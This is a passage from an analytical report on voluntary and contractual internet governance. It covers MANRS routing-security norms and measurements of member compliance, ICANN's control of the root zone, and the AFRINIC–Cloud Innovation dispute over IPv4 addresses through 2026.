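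Even when forums are easy to attend, each new meeting takes time from small delegations and civil society groups, which have few people to send. The Global Network Initiative reported that participants in discussions at a Geneva side event agreed that multilateral AI forums had created places for exchange, but found that the forums had not shown how anyone's contribution changed an outcome. Large developers lose nothing if less powerful participants spend their effort on a forum that makes no decisions.

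Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards obligations, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. That seems unlikely to happen at the New York meeting because the United States is opposed. They also suggest that the Dialogue could give governments and regulators practical tools to use under their own authority, such as model disclosure requirements and procurement standards. This would not require an international agreement on obligations. A ministry that buys AI services could put the requirements into its next contract, and a supplier that wanted the business would have to meet them even if its home government had not attended the Geneva meeting.

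## Voluntary norms for internet routing security

The UN forums ask so little of participants that there is hardly any conduct to measure. Since 2014, network operators have run a more demanding voluntary scheme, the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), whose members are asked to take specific technical measures. Many members compete with one another, and the scheme has no legal penalties. Researchers can check much of what members do from public data, so MANRS is probably the best-measured case of non-binding norms among rivals.

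### How networks find routes, and how they go wrong

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, which belong to telephone companies, cloud providers, universities, banks and others. Each network has a number, and most hold blocks of internet addresses. There is no central map, so networks announce routes to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol. A bank's network, for example, announces its address block to its internet provider, which passes the announcement to a larger carrier, which passes it to its own neighbours. Each network adds its number to the path, and within minutes routers around the world have a route to the bank. The protocol has no built-in check on whether a network really holds the addresses it announces.

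A network can therefore announce another network's block of addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and some of its neighbours will send it the traffic meant for that block. The damage is greater if it announces only a small part of the block, because routers choose the most specific route, however long the path. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, which was trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced some of YouTube's addresses. Its carrier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was lost. In 2018 thieves diverted traffic meant for Amazon's domain-name servers, sent users of a cryptocurrency site to a copy of it, and emptied some of their wallets.

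The carrier in Hong Kong could have prevented the YouTube outage by checking what its customer announced, but the harm fell on YouTube and its viewers. Du, Testart and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind Your MANRS* that a false route usually hurts a provider's customers more than the provider, and that it can be hard to detect. Checking also takes staff time, and a filter based on an outdated list may cut off a paying customer.

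### What MANRS asks of its members

The operators who started MANRS chose the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, as its host. An operator that joins must filter out false announcements from its customers, keep its contact details current so that others can reach it in an emergency, and register the routes it intends to announce. Operators are also encouraged to block traffic with forged source addresses, which is compulsory in a separate programme for cloud companies and content networks. Internet exchange points and equipment makers also have their own programmes.

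The Internet Society sent operators private monthly reports on their conformance. As of 2022, it would not publish details of who fell short, so a member that lapsed risked little embarrassment.

### Unsigned and signed registers of routes

To filter false routes, an operator needs a list of which networks may announce which addresses. The older list, the Internet Routing Registry, dates from the 1990s and is a collection of databases in which operators describe their own routes. Some of these databases have loose checks on who may add entries, and an entry can stay for years after the addresses have changed hands. In 2013 measurements that Du and colleagues cite, Khan and colleagues could match only 71 per cent of announcements to an entry.

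The newer list is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), introduced in 2012. The regional registry that allocated a block of addresses certifies the holder, who can then sign a statement naming the network that may announce the block and the smallest part of it that the network may announce separately. *SoK* (Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner, 2024) explains that other networks run software that regularly downloads these statements, verifies the chain of signatures and passes the results to their routers. The routers then classify each announcement as valid, invalid or not found. Networks that use the system drop invalid routes but accept those with no signed statement, since many holders have not signed yet.

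Signing changes the incentives because it protects the signer. Suppose false routes would cost a bank an average of h a year, and networks carrying a share v of its traffic check routes and drop invalid ones. Signing saves the bank roughly v × h a year, so it is worth doing if that exceeds the cost. This is close to an assurance game, because signing is useless if nobody checks (v is zero) and checking is useless if nobody has signed. If a few large carriers start checking, they can raise v for everyone, which gives many address holders a reason to sign even if they have made no commitment to a forum.

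A holder that names the wrong network in a signed statement also harms itself, because other networks soon drop its genuine route and it loses traffic. A mistake in the older registry is less likely to have any consequence. Du and colleagues examined six organisations that fell short of the registration standard and found that only about 1 per cent of the invalid routes conflicted with a signed statement. Almost all the rest conflicted with entries in the older registry.

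The system still has gaps. A signed statement covers only the network at the end of the path, so an attacker can pass the check by announcing a false path that ends at the genuine network. Mirdita and colleagues found at least one documented vulnerability in 56 per cent of the installations that check signatures. They also report that signed statements covered nearly half of address blocks in 2024 and that at least 27 per cent of networks dropped invalid routes, although an estimate from the previous year was only 12.3 per cent. Some networks still free-ride, because a small network whose carrier filters out invalid routes is fairly safe without checking routes itself.

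### Registration and filtering in 2022

Du and colleagues were the first to assess independently how well members met the main routing requirements. They checked the membership list of 1 May 2022 against public records of route announcements, which researchers collect at many points on the internet. They counted an announcement as properly registered if it had a valid signed statement or, if it had none, an acceptable entry in the older registry. Ordinary operators had to register at least 90 per cent of their routes properly, and cloud and content networks all of them.

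Of 849 operator networks, 810 (95 per cent) met the registration standard, though that count includes 95 networks that announced no routes. Eighteen of the 21 cloud and content networks met their stricter standard, and more than 98 per cent of the other three's routes were compliant. The 39 operator networks that failed belonged to 15 organisations, one of which accounted for 24 of them. Most failures were persistent, with 35 networks falling short in every weekly snapshot over three months.

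Non-members also did fairly well, with about 87 per cent of the address space they announced in order, compared with nearly 98 per cent for members. The gap was larger for signed statements, which MANRS recommended but didn't require. These covered 58 per cent of members' address space and 30 per cent of non-members'. Among small networks, 264 of 433 members had signed statements for every route they announced, compared with about a quarter of non-members.

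Du and colleagues report that over 83 per cent of member networks fully met the filtering requirement, meaning that they passed on no improper announcements from their customers. This figure includes networks that could not fail because they passed on no customer announcements. Without them, 301 of 435 networks, or 69 per cent, met the requirement. The results depend heavily on network size.

| Size of member network | Passed on customers' routes | Fully met the filtering standard |
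|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 customer networks) | 104 | 101 (97%) |
| Medium (3 to 180) | 307 | 200 (65%) |
| Large (more than 180) | 24 | 0 |

The standard is strict for large networks, because a single bad route among thousands means failure. For the median large member, 2.5 per cent of the customer routes it passed on were improper. The share was less than 15 per cent for the worst large member and 41 per cent for the worst large non-member. Two operators told the researchers that complicated business relationships and outdated equipment made the requirements hard to meet.

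Large networks also carry most of the routes. Du's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (APNIC, 2023) updated the analysis to November 2022 and found that 85 per cent of member networks met the filtering standard. But the 141 that failed carried about 97 per cent of the address space that members passed on. Only 1.5 per cent of that space was wrongly registered, so the large members were not performing badly. The share of members that pass is therefore a poor measure of filtering in the networks where it matters most.

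It is less clear that members filter better than comparable non-members. Du and colleagues found that 11 of the 24 large members passed on no routes that conflicted with a signed statement, compared with 31 of 86 large non-members. With so few networks, the difference could be due to chance, although the worst large members were clearly better than the worst large non-members. Among medium-sized networks, 91 per cent of members and 92 per cent of non-members passed on no such routes. An earlier test, in *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018), suggested that the 120 or so networks then in MANRS filtered unusual paths more tightly than others.

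Researchers can only infer that a network filters bad routes from the fact that those routes did not travel through it, which also happens when another network stops them first. The filtering figures for both members and non-members are therefore probably too high.

Organisations can also choose which of their networks to enrol. In 2022, 117 members announced some of their addresses from networks outside the scheme, and eight of them announced all their addresses that way. Members could easily cheat by leaving out badly run networks, but in most of the cases that Du and colleagues examined closely, the unlisted networks were in good order. One operator said it had probably forgotten to enrol some newer ones.

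Inattention also seems to explain some of the failures. The researchers told six organisations about their errors, and five replied. Two had found and corrected the cause, and the other three were investigating. Two of the five people who replied did not know that MANRS sent monthly reports, though they may not have been the designated contacts. Better reports could help operators like these without any change in their incentives.

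### Forged source addresses

Every packet of data carries the address of its supposed sender, but the sending computer can write in any address. An attacker can send thousands of small requests to servers under a victim's address, and the servers flood the victim with much longer replies. Such attacks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reached 1.35 terabits per second in 2018.

A provider knows which addresses its customers hold, so it can drop packets they send with any other source address. This filter protects only other networks from the provider's customers, while the provider pays for it and remains exposed to forged traffic from every network without one. All providers would be better off if they all filtered, yet each saves money by leaving the job to others, which makes this a free-rider problem with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a signature, a filter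 does not become more useful to its owner as more providers adopt the practice.

*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) reported tests in which volunteers' computers tried to send forged packets from whatever network they were on. At least a quarter of the networks tested over the previous year let such packets out, and the researchers found no measurable improvement over a decade. MANRS then had 205 participating organisations, of which 159 had publicly committed to filtering.

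The researchers had direct tests from 99 member networks, and forged packets got out of only 11. But MANRS asked applicants to submit a test result, so operators probably ran many of these tests on a part of the network they had chosen. The researchers also had tests from 108 member networks, run from behind a router that shares one address among several devices, as most home routers do. Visitors or customers are more likely to have run these. Forged packets got out of 25 per cent of these networks, compared with 22 per cent of networks in general. Luckie and colleagues concluded there was no evidence that operators who promised to filter were more likely to do it. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

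In the same study, at least two-thirds of the networks tested accepted packets from outside that claimed to come from inside. Blocking those packets would have protected the networks themselves, which suggests that incentives don't fully explain what operators do.

### Reading the 2025 figures

*Martians Among Us* (Anghel, Lone and colleagues, 2025) examines a related fault. Some addresses are reserved for private use, such as those a home router gives to laptops, and should never appear as the sender of a packet that crosses from one network to another. The researchers studied traces of internet paths from one day a month between 2017 and 2023. For 2023, they identified 6,922 networks that had passed on packets with private or other invalid sender addresses, and 359 of these networks were in MANRS.

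Members made up 5 per cent of the offenders but less than 2 per cent of all networks. About 28 per cent of the 1,261 networks in the membership data were on the list of offenders, compared with roughly 9 per cent of the 75,000 or so networks outside MANRS. This gap does not show that members were three times worse, because a network can pass on a stray packet only if it carries other networks' traffic, and researchers will notice only if one of their traced paths crosses it. Most of the internet's networks are small and carry little or no traffic for others, while MANRS has a larger share of carriers. The study does not compare members and non-members of similar size that appeared in the traces about equally often, which a fair comparison would require.

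MANRS records from May 2024 marked 235 of the 359 members as conforming to the action on forged addresses. This does not prove that they had broken a promise, because some may have fixed the fault after 2023. A network may also block forged packets from customers but let its own routers send error messages from private addresses, which Anghel and colleagues accept may be a separate fault from failing to block customers' forged packets. The action is also only a recommendation for ordinary operators. Still, networks with the label often do not drop packets with impossible sender addresses.

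### Why joining and improving are hard to separate

Operators who already take security seriously can easily join MANRS, and the scheme checks applicants, so members would probably outperform non-members even if membership had changed nobody's behaviour. For example, the share of members' address space with signed statements rose sharply after 2020, which Du and colleagues attribute to the new programme for cloud and content networks. Amazon and Cloudflare were among the companies that joined. The programme may have prompted some of them to sign, but if they had already signed or were about to, the share rose only because the membership changed. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to track networks before and after they joined and compare them with similar networks that stayed out.

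Self-selection makes the 2019 result on forged addresses more discouraging. If conscientious operators are more likely to join, members should have done better than average even if the norms had no effect, but they apparently did not.

Luckie and colleagues reported that the number of networks fixing the fault that let forged packets out rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month after the researchers began naming offenders on operators' public mailing lists, but they had no control group. A later experiment avoided the selection problem, though it tested reminders rather than membership. In *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 2,320 operators whose networks had the fault to receive one of several kinds of notice or none. Some notices went to the operators privately, and others went through national computer emergency teams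 or public mailing lists. Some also compared the operator with its peers or appealed to reciprocity.

About a third of the operators who received no notice fixed the problem, or at least stopped showing signs of it, and the proportion was almost the same for every type of message. Operators on the public mailing list in Brazil did a little better, but the researchers thought this could plausibly be due to chance, given how many comparisons they had made. In a follow-up survey, nine out of ten respondents said they already knew their networks lacked the filter, and they blamed a lack of time and expertise. Only 32 operators replied, so they may not be typical.

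Notices and appeals to peer behaviour therefore seem to have little effect on this fault. Reputation might still matter if customers chose providers by their record, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Audits, buyers and regulators

MANRS has continued to grow, though more slowly. The Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit, took over as its secretariat in January 2024. According to the Alliance's *MANRS Update* (2025), participants rose from 1,071 in November 2023 to 1,205 in December 2024, an average of about ten a month. The Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,300 in June 2026, an average increase of at least five a month since then, and acknowledges that growth has flattened. The number of participants is a poor guide to MANRS's reach. A campaign in Brazil brought in many small networks, but the 184 Brazilian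 networks enrolled by 2022 held only a quarter of one per cent of the world's routed address space, while China Telecom alone brought in about 4 per cent when it joined in 2020.

Before that meeting, the secretariat had surveyed the community about how to revise the scheme. Respondents, mostly experienced participants, were broadly satisfied with the actions and asked for clearer wording and stronger auditing rather than higher standards. This is consistent with the measurements. Operators who carry out the actions have little to fear from an audit and may resent sharing a label with those who don't. Outsiders can already download conformance results for individual networks, which makes public comparison easier than it was in 2022.

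The secretariat has also proposed a programme for companies that buy internet and cloud services. Large companies rarely treat routing as their concern, and the Internet Society reports that signed statements covered relatively little of the address space of leading American companies in finance, health and the car industry. If a bank required routing security in its contracts, a provider that ignored it would lose revenue as well as goodwill. Work on these purchasing standards began several years ago but has moved slowly. At the end of 2024, the working group had 78 participants, about ten of them active.

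Other bodies have begun to use the norms. LAC-IX, the Latin American association of internet exchange points, has adopted MANRS as a key guideline for new exchanges seeking to join. EU rules on the digital resilience of financial firms and the security of essential services increasingly cover suppliers too. Nick Hilliard of the Irish exchange INEX, who chaired one session of the June meeting, warned that if the industry did not define good standards, someone else would.

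American regulators had already moved in that direction. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into routing security in 2022 and proposed reporting requirements in May 2024. The Global Cyber Alliance and the Internet Society argued against regulating the routing protocol. Their position is a little awkward, because the possibility of regulation gives reluctant operators one of the better reasons to take a voluntary scheme seriously.

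### How much the norms achieved

Members' own improvement can have added roughly five percentage points at most to the share of the world's routed address space covered by signed registration. In May 2022 signed statements covered 35 per cent of that space and 30 per cent of the space that non-members announced, so the total would have been 30 per cent if members had signed at the same rate as everyone else. Non-members held about 70 per cent of the signed space. The estimate excludes any influence that members had on others through training or example, which could be substantial but nobody has measured.

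Local campaigns can apparently raise signed registration as much as membership does. APNIC reports that members had a higher rate of signed registration in every region except Asia-Pacific, where many non-members in Japan and Taiwan had signed. Du suggests that outreach by the registries there may be the reason.

Large operators probably did more than the norms to make signatures useful. Several major carriers began dropping invalid routes between 2018 and 2020, including AT&T in February 2019, and each decision protected signers far beyond the carrier's own customers. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) argues that networks whose main business is routing have their own reasons to check signatures. MANRS may have made the decision easier by treating such checks as normal practice, but carriers had a commercial reason to check anyway.

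There is less evidence that customers made much difference, and MANRS's need for a new programme for buyers suggests that they were not already demanding routing security. Encouragement from funders also seems to have achieved little. When universities applied for certain network grants, the US National Science Foundation asked them to address forged traffic. Luckie and colleagues found no observable effect, though they had only 22 grant winners to examine. They contrast such encouragement with the US government's requirement that its own websites use encrypted connections, which they consider a success.

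Law cannot explain most of the early growth in membership. More than 800 networks had joined by May 2022, when the American inquiry had just begun. Some operators may have joined to prevent regulation they expected, but there is no good way to tell how many.

Neither the norms nor the large operators have solved the problem of forged source addresses. Luckie and colleagues thought the only likely remedy for the many remaining networks was for equipment makers to switch the filter on by default, so that removing it would take effort. The MANRS programme for equipment makers had six participants at the end of 2024, the same number as a year earlier.

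## How internet names and addresses are allocated

Network operators can ignore the MANRS routing norms and keep operating, but they need internet addresses to run a network. The bodies that allocate addresses and domain names ration a limited supply and hold recipients to rules, although no treaty gives them that authority. They make policy in open meetings and on mailing lists, as many multistakeholder forums do. Unlike the routing norms, these policies bind recipients because the bodies write them into contracts.

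### One register for everyone

A computer looking for www.example.com starts from the root zone, which lists the servers that keep the names ending in .com. Those servers direct it to the one that holds the records for example.com. Twelve organisations run the servers that publish the root zone, and ICANN has little legal power to make most of them publish its version. They do so because a server with a different list would send its users to the wrong places.

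Rivals have tried to set up other lists. In 2001 an American company, New.net, sold names under endings such as .shop and .kids that ICANN had not approved. People could reach sites with these names only if they had installed New.net's software or their internet provider had a deal with the company. Shops had little reason to pay for names that most customers couldn't reach, and because few shops used the names, customers had little reason to install the software. Naming systems built on blockchains, such as Namecoin, later had the same problem. This is an assurance game in which one outcome is strongly favoured, since everyone does best by using the list that everyone else already uses.

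ICANN uses contracts to turn that advantage into obligations. It has a contract with each company that runs a general ending such as .com, and with each registrar, a retailer that sells names to the public. A registrar that breaks its contract can lose its accreditation and the right to sell names under those endings. In 2007 ICANN revoked the accreditation of RegisterFly, whose customers had been losing names they had paid for, and another registrar took over roughly 850,000 names. ICANN has much less power over the operators of country endings such as .ru and .ke, because many of them have only exchanged letters with it or have no agreement with it at all.

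The US government gave up its part in the system in 2016. In March 2014, nine months after the first Snowden disclosures, the Commerce Department said it would let its contract with ICANN lapse if the internet's users and operators could agree on a replacement that no government or intergovernmental body controlled. They took two years to agree on a plan, which gave representatives of ICANN's participating groups the power to remove its board and reject its budget. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts can give it orders.

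The most public test of ICANN's restraint came in 2022. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN asking for "strict sanctions". He wanted it to revoke Russia's country domains, arrange for the certificates that secure Russian websites to be cancelled, and shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2022), replied that ICANN was an independent technical organisation. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*, he also said it had "no sanction-levying authority". The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand* reports that Ukraine also wrote, unsuccessfully, to the registry that allocates addresses in Europe.

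ICANN had a practical reason to refuse as well as a principled one. Russian networks could have kept using a copy of the old list, and a 2019 law already required them to prepare for that. Other governments would have seen that the shared list could be used against them, and some would probably have built their own. A body whose power depends on everyone using the same list can't freely use that power for purposes its users dispute.

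### Allocation by need

Internet addresses pass through a similar chain. ICANN's numbering arm gave large blocks to five regional registries, which pass smaller blocks to internet providers, universities and companies. The registries are ARIN for North America, RIPE NCC for Europe and the Middle East, APNIC for Asia and the Pacific, LACNIC for Latin America, and AFRINIC for Africa and the Indian Ocean. Each is a non-profit corporation under the law of the country where it is headquartered.

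Anyone can propose a change to a registry's policy by writing to a public mailing list. Participants debate it there and at open meetings, and volunteer chairs judge whether the remaining objections are serious enough to block it. If they are not, the proposal goes to the board. The paying members, a narrower group than the people who write the rules, elect the board.

For decades the main rule was that applicants received what they could show they needed. An internet provider would describe its network, estimate how many customers it would add over the next year or so and receive a block of about that many addresses. To get more, it typically had to show that it was using about 80 per cent of the addresses it already had. It paid an annual fee that covered the registry's costs and was unrelated to what the addresses might sell for. Applicants gained little by exaggerating their needs, since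 addresses were nearly free and they could ask for more when they ran out.

The older internet addresses, known as IPv4, are 32 binary digits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. The newer ones, IPv6, have 128 digits and will not run out in the foreseeable future. But a device with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so most networks still need some IPv4 addresses. ICANN handed out its last large IPv4 blocks in February 2011. Asia's registry was down to its final reserve that April and Europe's in 2012, and North America's ran out in 2015. The African registry's supply lasted longest, which made it attractive to people with customers outside Africa.

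A market in addresses was already forming in 2011, when Microsoft bought 666,624 of them from the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel for $7.5 million, or $11.25 each. Ten years later an address cost more than $50, though prices have since fallen a long way. The registries mostly decided to regulate this trade because, if they had banned it, holders would have sold addresses without telling them and the registers would have become unreliable. ARIN still asked buyers to show that they needed the addresses, while RIPE NCC largely dropped the requirement. AFRINIC allowed transfers only within its own region.

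A holder can also lease its addresses to a customer, who often uses them on another continent, while the holder's name stays in the register. Early policymakers gave leasing little thought, because nobody rented addresses when a registry would provide them for the price of a membership.

Breaking the rules had become profitable, and some applicants did it. Micfo, a company in South Carolina, used shell companies to obtain more than 700,000 addresses from ARIN. When ARIN found out, Micfo went to court to keep them. Their contract required arbitration, which ARIN won in 2019, and Micfo's owner later pleaded guilty to fraud. ARIN could therefore enforce its rules against a determined member, at least where the deception was plain and the dispute went quickly to an arbitrator.

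### The dispute between AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation

AFRINIC's largest dispute is with Cloud Innovation, a company registered in Seychelles and controlled by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* reports that AFRINIC gave the company a block of addresses in July 2013 and three more over the next three years, for a total of 6,291,456 addresses. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put the company's fees to the registry at about $10,000 a year and the rent it charged at $2 to $3 per address per year. If it leased every address at those rates, it would take in $12.6 million to $18.9 million a year. Its actual income is not public and may be much lower.

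AFRINIC relies on the contract that recipients sign. According to CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa’s 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses*, the contract provides that addresses are not property, that members may use them only to the extent of their demonstrated need, and that a member in breach may have to return them. In an August statement, AFRINIC (2022) said that Cloud Innovation had received the addresses for needs it described in the region and was using them beyond the scope of the contract. It added that Africa had less than 6 per cent of the world's supply.

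ARIN supported AFRINIC, its sister registry. It looked at where networks were announcing the addresses and concluded that the overwhelming majority were in use outside Africa, with routes from Hong Kong and the United States. ARIN (2021) also noted that the company itself said it mostly leased its addresses to others, and thought AFRINIC appeared to be within its rights to reclaim them. ARIN isn't neutral, since its own contracts depend on the same principle. Routing data can also mislead, because a network may announce an address far from the person using it.

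Cloud Innovation denies that it broke the contract and has argued that AFRINIC's policies did not prohibit what it did. *Cloud Innovation's contract and the limits of retrospective interpretation*, published by BTW Media, an outlet sympathetic to the company, contends that AFRINIC must prove which version of the rules governed each block at the relevant time. This is reasonable because the company received its blocks over several years. The article also accepts that Cloud Innovation could not limit its duties to those it had in 2013 if it later renewed on terms that included new policies.

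The company's barristers, Wilberforce Chambers, present the case as one about a member's rights, in which AFRINIC is trying to oust their client and "forfeit its valuable internet resources". In *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* (2022), Lu told European network operators that he objected only to AFRINIC's leadership at the time, not to the institution, and that his businesses depended on the numbering system. There was reason to distrust the management, since an audit that AFRINIC published in January 2021 found that people had misappropriated about four million other addresses, partly through changes insiders made to its records.

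Courts in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, have issued many interim rulings on who may do what. They have not yet decided whether Cloud Innovation broke its contract.

### From a breach notice to receivership

AFRINIC first asked Cloud Innovation to explain its use of the addresses in June 2020. On 10 March 2021 it sent a formal letter saying the company was in breach. The company went to court, and on 29 March a judge granted an interim injunction against AFRINIC. Another ruling set the injunction aside on 7 July, according to a notice from AFRINIC to its members (AFRINIC, 2022).

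AFRINIC then revoked the company's membership, and under its bylaws a member that leaves must return its addresses. Cloud Innovation went back to court, and the revocation did not last. According to the company, as Nkosi (2026) reports in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, a 2021 order barred AFRINIC from ending Cloud Innovation's membership, reclaiming its addresses or removing it from the public register.

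Later in July 2021, Cloud Innovation obtained a freeze on AFRINIC's bank accounts as security for damages it was claiming. AFRINIC could not access its money for some months, according to Sookun's *The decision to end Cloud Innovation Ltd's membership and reclaim number resources*. In September, Cloud Innovation also tried and failed to attach AFRINIC's unallocated addresses. The freeze put far more pressure on AFRINIC than the original injunction had, because a registry needs money for salaries and machines whatever the merits of a contract dispute.

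AFRINIC won some rulings. Kayihura (2022), then AFRINIC's chief executive, told members in *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* that on 14 February the court had dismissed Cloud Innovation's appeal over the first injunction. But AFRINIC's *Court Cases* shows that a separate application, filed in December 2021, produced an injunction, so the dismissal changed little. The list also records an injunction from a court in Seychelles that Mauritius had not recognised. By August 2022 AFRINIC counted more than 25 lawsuits by Lu and his associates.

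The litigation stopped AFRINIC from holding elections to replace directors whose terms were running out. Kayihura left in November 2022. AFRINIC had no working board from that year, which soon became a legal handicap in itself.

In September 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the commercial division of the Supreme Court to place AFRINIC under a receiver, an official who runs a company for the court. The judge agreed and gave the receiver six months to hold an election while keeping AFRINIC's assets intact. AFRINIC appealed to the Supreme Court of Mauritius in *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024). Cloud Innovation objected that AFRINIC's lawyers had no authority to bring the appeal. They had been instructed under an August 2021 board resolution that let Kayihura appoint lawyers. allAfrica's *Reconstitution urgente d'un conseil d'administration pour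 Afrinic Ltd* reported in October 2024 that the judges held this power had lapsed when he left. They dismissed the appeal and gave the receiver two months to hold the election.

AFRINIC could not contest the receivership because it had no chief executive or board, and it could elect a board only through the receiver. This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. The judges applied ordinary company law, which requires someone with proper authority to instruct a company's lawyers.

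### The elections of 2025

The vote finally opened on 18 June 2025 under a new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) treated the election as a possible way out of the legal conflicts and AFRINIC's internal corruption. The election collapsed within a week.

Members complained that people had cast proxy votes in their names without their knowledge, and the committee in charge suspended voting. Several parties went to the police. ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025), an account by South Africa's association of internet providers, says that the receiver announced on 25 June that counting had continued, then annulled the election that evening. ISPA, ICANN and the Mauritian government had all objected to the election. The court gave him until 30 September to hold another.

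On 18 June, before polling day, ICANN asked the court to make the receiver tell members publicly what Cloud Innovation's status was, according to a communiqué from AFRINIC. An order of 11 June had directed AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation to its register of members under the Companies Act. Members of that kind have powers over AFRINIC, including the appointment of directors, whereas most address holders are "resource members" with narrower rights. On 19 June the court said orally that Cloud Innovation was simply a resource member. The two sides have argued since then about whether the 11 June order or the oral statement governs.

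In July Cloud Innovation petitioned the court to wind up AFRINIC and, according to AFRINIC (2025), to appoint a liquidator of Cloud Innovation's choice. It argued that after the failed election, only liquidation and a supervised handover could protect the networks that depend on the registry. This is hard to reconcile with Lu's assurance in 2022 that he had no issue with the institution, although he could reply that three years of paralysis had changed his mind. Mauritius's prime minister responded by having AFRINIC designated a "declared company", which allowed an official investigation.

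The second election, held in September, filled all eight seats on the board, and AFRINIC called the turnout unprecedented. Opponents challenged the result in court. BTW Media lists nine alleged violations, including disputes over the nomination committee and voting rights. The receiver and the new board jointly announced that he had applied on 8 October 2025 to end the receivership. Cloud Innovation objected to his discharge.

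### The position in late 2026

AFRINIC now has a board as well as a receiver, who was still acting for it in November 2026. It has named Mike Silber as chief executive from 1 January 2027 and serves 2,625 members, according to *A hidden layer beneath Africa's digital future*, an article by Otieno, one of its managers. Its open policy meetings have resumed. It kept approving applications for addresses throughout the receivership, though AFRINIC says that Cloud Innovation has asked the court to stop the approvals and has objected to any change in the bylaws.

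The winding-up petition is still pending. On 14 May 2026, the court allowed ICANN to join the case (AFRINIC, 2026). Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role* reports ICANN's argument that the addresses do not belong to AFRINIC, so a liquidator could not distribute them to creditors. On the same day, the court ordered Cloud Innovation to stop publishing claims that the judges had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. AFRINIC's *Court Update* (2026) says that such a claim had come from Larus, which it describes as a subsidiary of Cloud Innovation.

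The consultant Emmanuel Vitus reports in CircleID that the court has since reinstated the petition over objections from AFRINIC and ICANN, and that it should come before the court again in February 2027. He relies largely on an unnamed judge and other unnamed sources for both points, and found no published order setting the date.

The membership dispute is no closer to being resolved. In October 2026 Cloud Innovation had the June 2025 order executed, and its name appeared on the Mauritian company register in an entry dated 9 October. On 29 October the receiver demanded that the registrar of companies remove it. Nkosi reports that AFRINIC relies on the oral ruling of 19 June 2025, while Cloud Innovation wants to know which court order authorises a removal. Cloud Innovation still holds its addresses more than five years after the breach letter.

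### When the addresses became valuable

The same contract was much easier to enforce when AFRINIC began operating in 2005. At that time, a provider that lost addresses could usually get others by showing need, so it had little reason to spend much on lawyers. By 2021, a large holder could replace its addresses only at market prices.

A member with many addresses could also earn a lot by delaying enforcement. Suppose a member makes R a year from its addresses, a lawsuit costs it C a year, and the case lasts T years. Even if it is certain to lose, it gains (R − C) × T by fighting, provided that an injunction lets it keep the addresses until the case ends and that it doesn't have to return the rent. For a company leasing 6.3 million addresses at $2 each a year, R is $12.6 million. For a small provider with 1,024 addresses, R is about $2,000, which would cover very little legal work. So the rule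 became very hard to enforce against the largest members, although it remained easy to enforce against nearly all the others.

This does not prove that Cloud Innovation sued to delay, because a company that sincerely believed it had kept its contract would also have asked for an injunction when AFRINIC threatened its main business. But a registry has to expect both kinds of opponent once its members' holdings are worth this much.

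AFRINIC's members had much weaker reasons to fight. AFRINIC says the lawsuits have cost it millions of dollars in legal fees, which its members ultimately pay. If it had recovered all six million addresses, a typical member might have received a few thousand, whether or not that member had voted or helped with the costs. Kenya's association of internet providers did at one point ask for donations to keep the registry running.

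Mauritian law then decided most of what happened. AFRINIC serves Africa, but Tanaka (2026) points out that it is a Mauritian company limited by guarantee and has no international immunity. A member could therefore seek the remedies that company law offers mistreated shareholders, including receivership and winding-up. Legislators designed these remedies for businesses whose owners can divide the remaining assets. In court, the policies that AFRINIC's community had agreed on its mailing lists mattered mainly as contract terms, and the network operators and civil society groups that had written them had no special standing.

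All five registries ran short of addresses, but only AFRINIC lost its board, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. AFRINIC had also suffered internal fraud, and its bylaws left it exposed when directors' terms expired. ARIN's contract sent its dispute with Micfo to an arbitrator, whereas AFRINIC's dispute with Cloud Innovation went through the ordinary courts. A sounder organisation might have kept its board through the same lawsuits. Still, Cloud Innovation held more than eight times as many addresses as Micfo, and no other registry has faced a member with so much to lose.

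AFRINIC keeps the register, so there was little doubt about its formal power over Cloud Innovation's addresses. If it had deleted the company's entry, many carriers would in time have stopped accepting the routes, and customers would have stopped paying rent. The court's injunctions took that power away by ordering AFRINIC to leave the entry alone. They protected Cloud Innovation everywhere because everyone else kept consulting AFRINIC's register.

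### New rules for recognising registries

The crisis exposed a gap in the rules that connect the registries to ICANN. A 2001 policy, ICP-2, sets out what a body must show to be recognised as a regional registry but barely covers registries that later stop working. In late 2023 the Number Resource Organization (NRO), through which the five registries coordinate, asked its advisory council to revise the policy. A speaker at ICANN's *Address Supporting Organization Information Session* (2026) said the aim was to make the registries more accountable and to allow a registry that failed in its duties to be removed.

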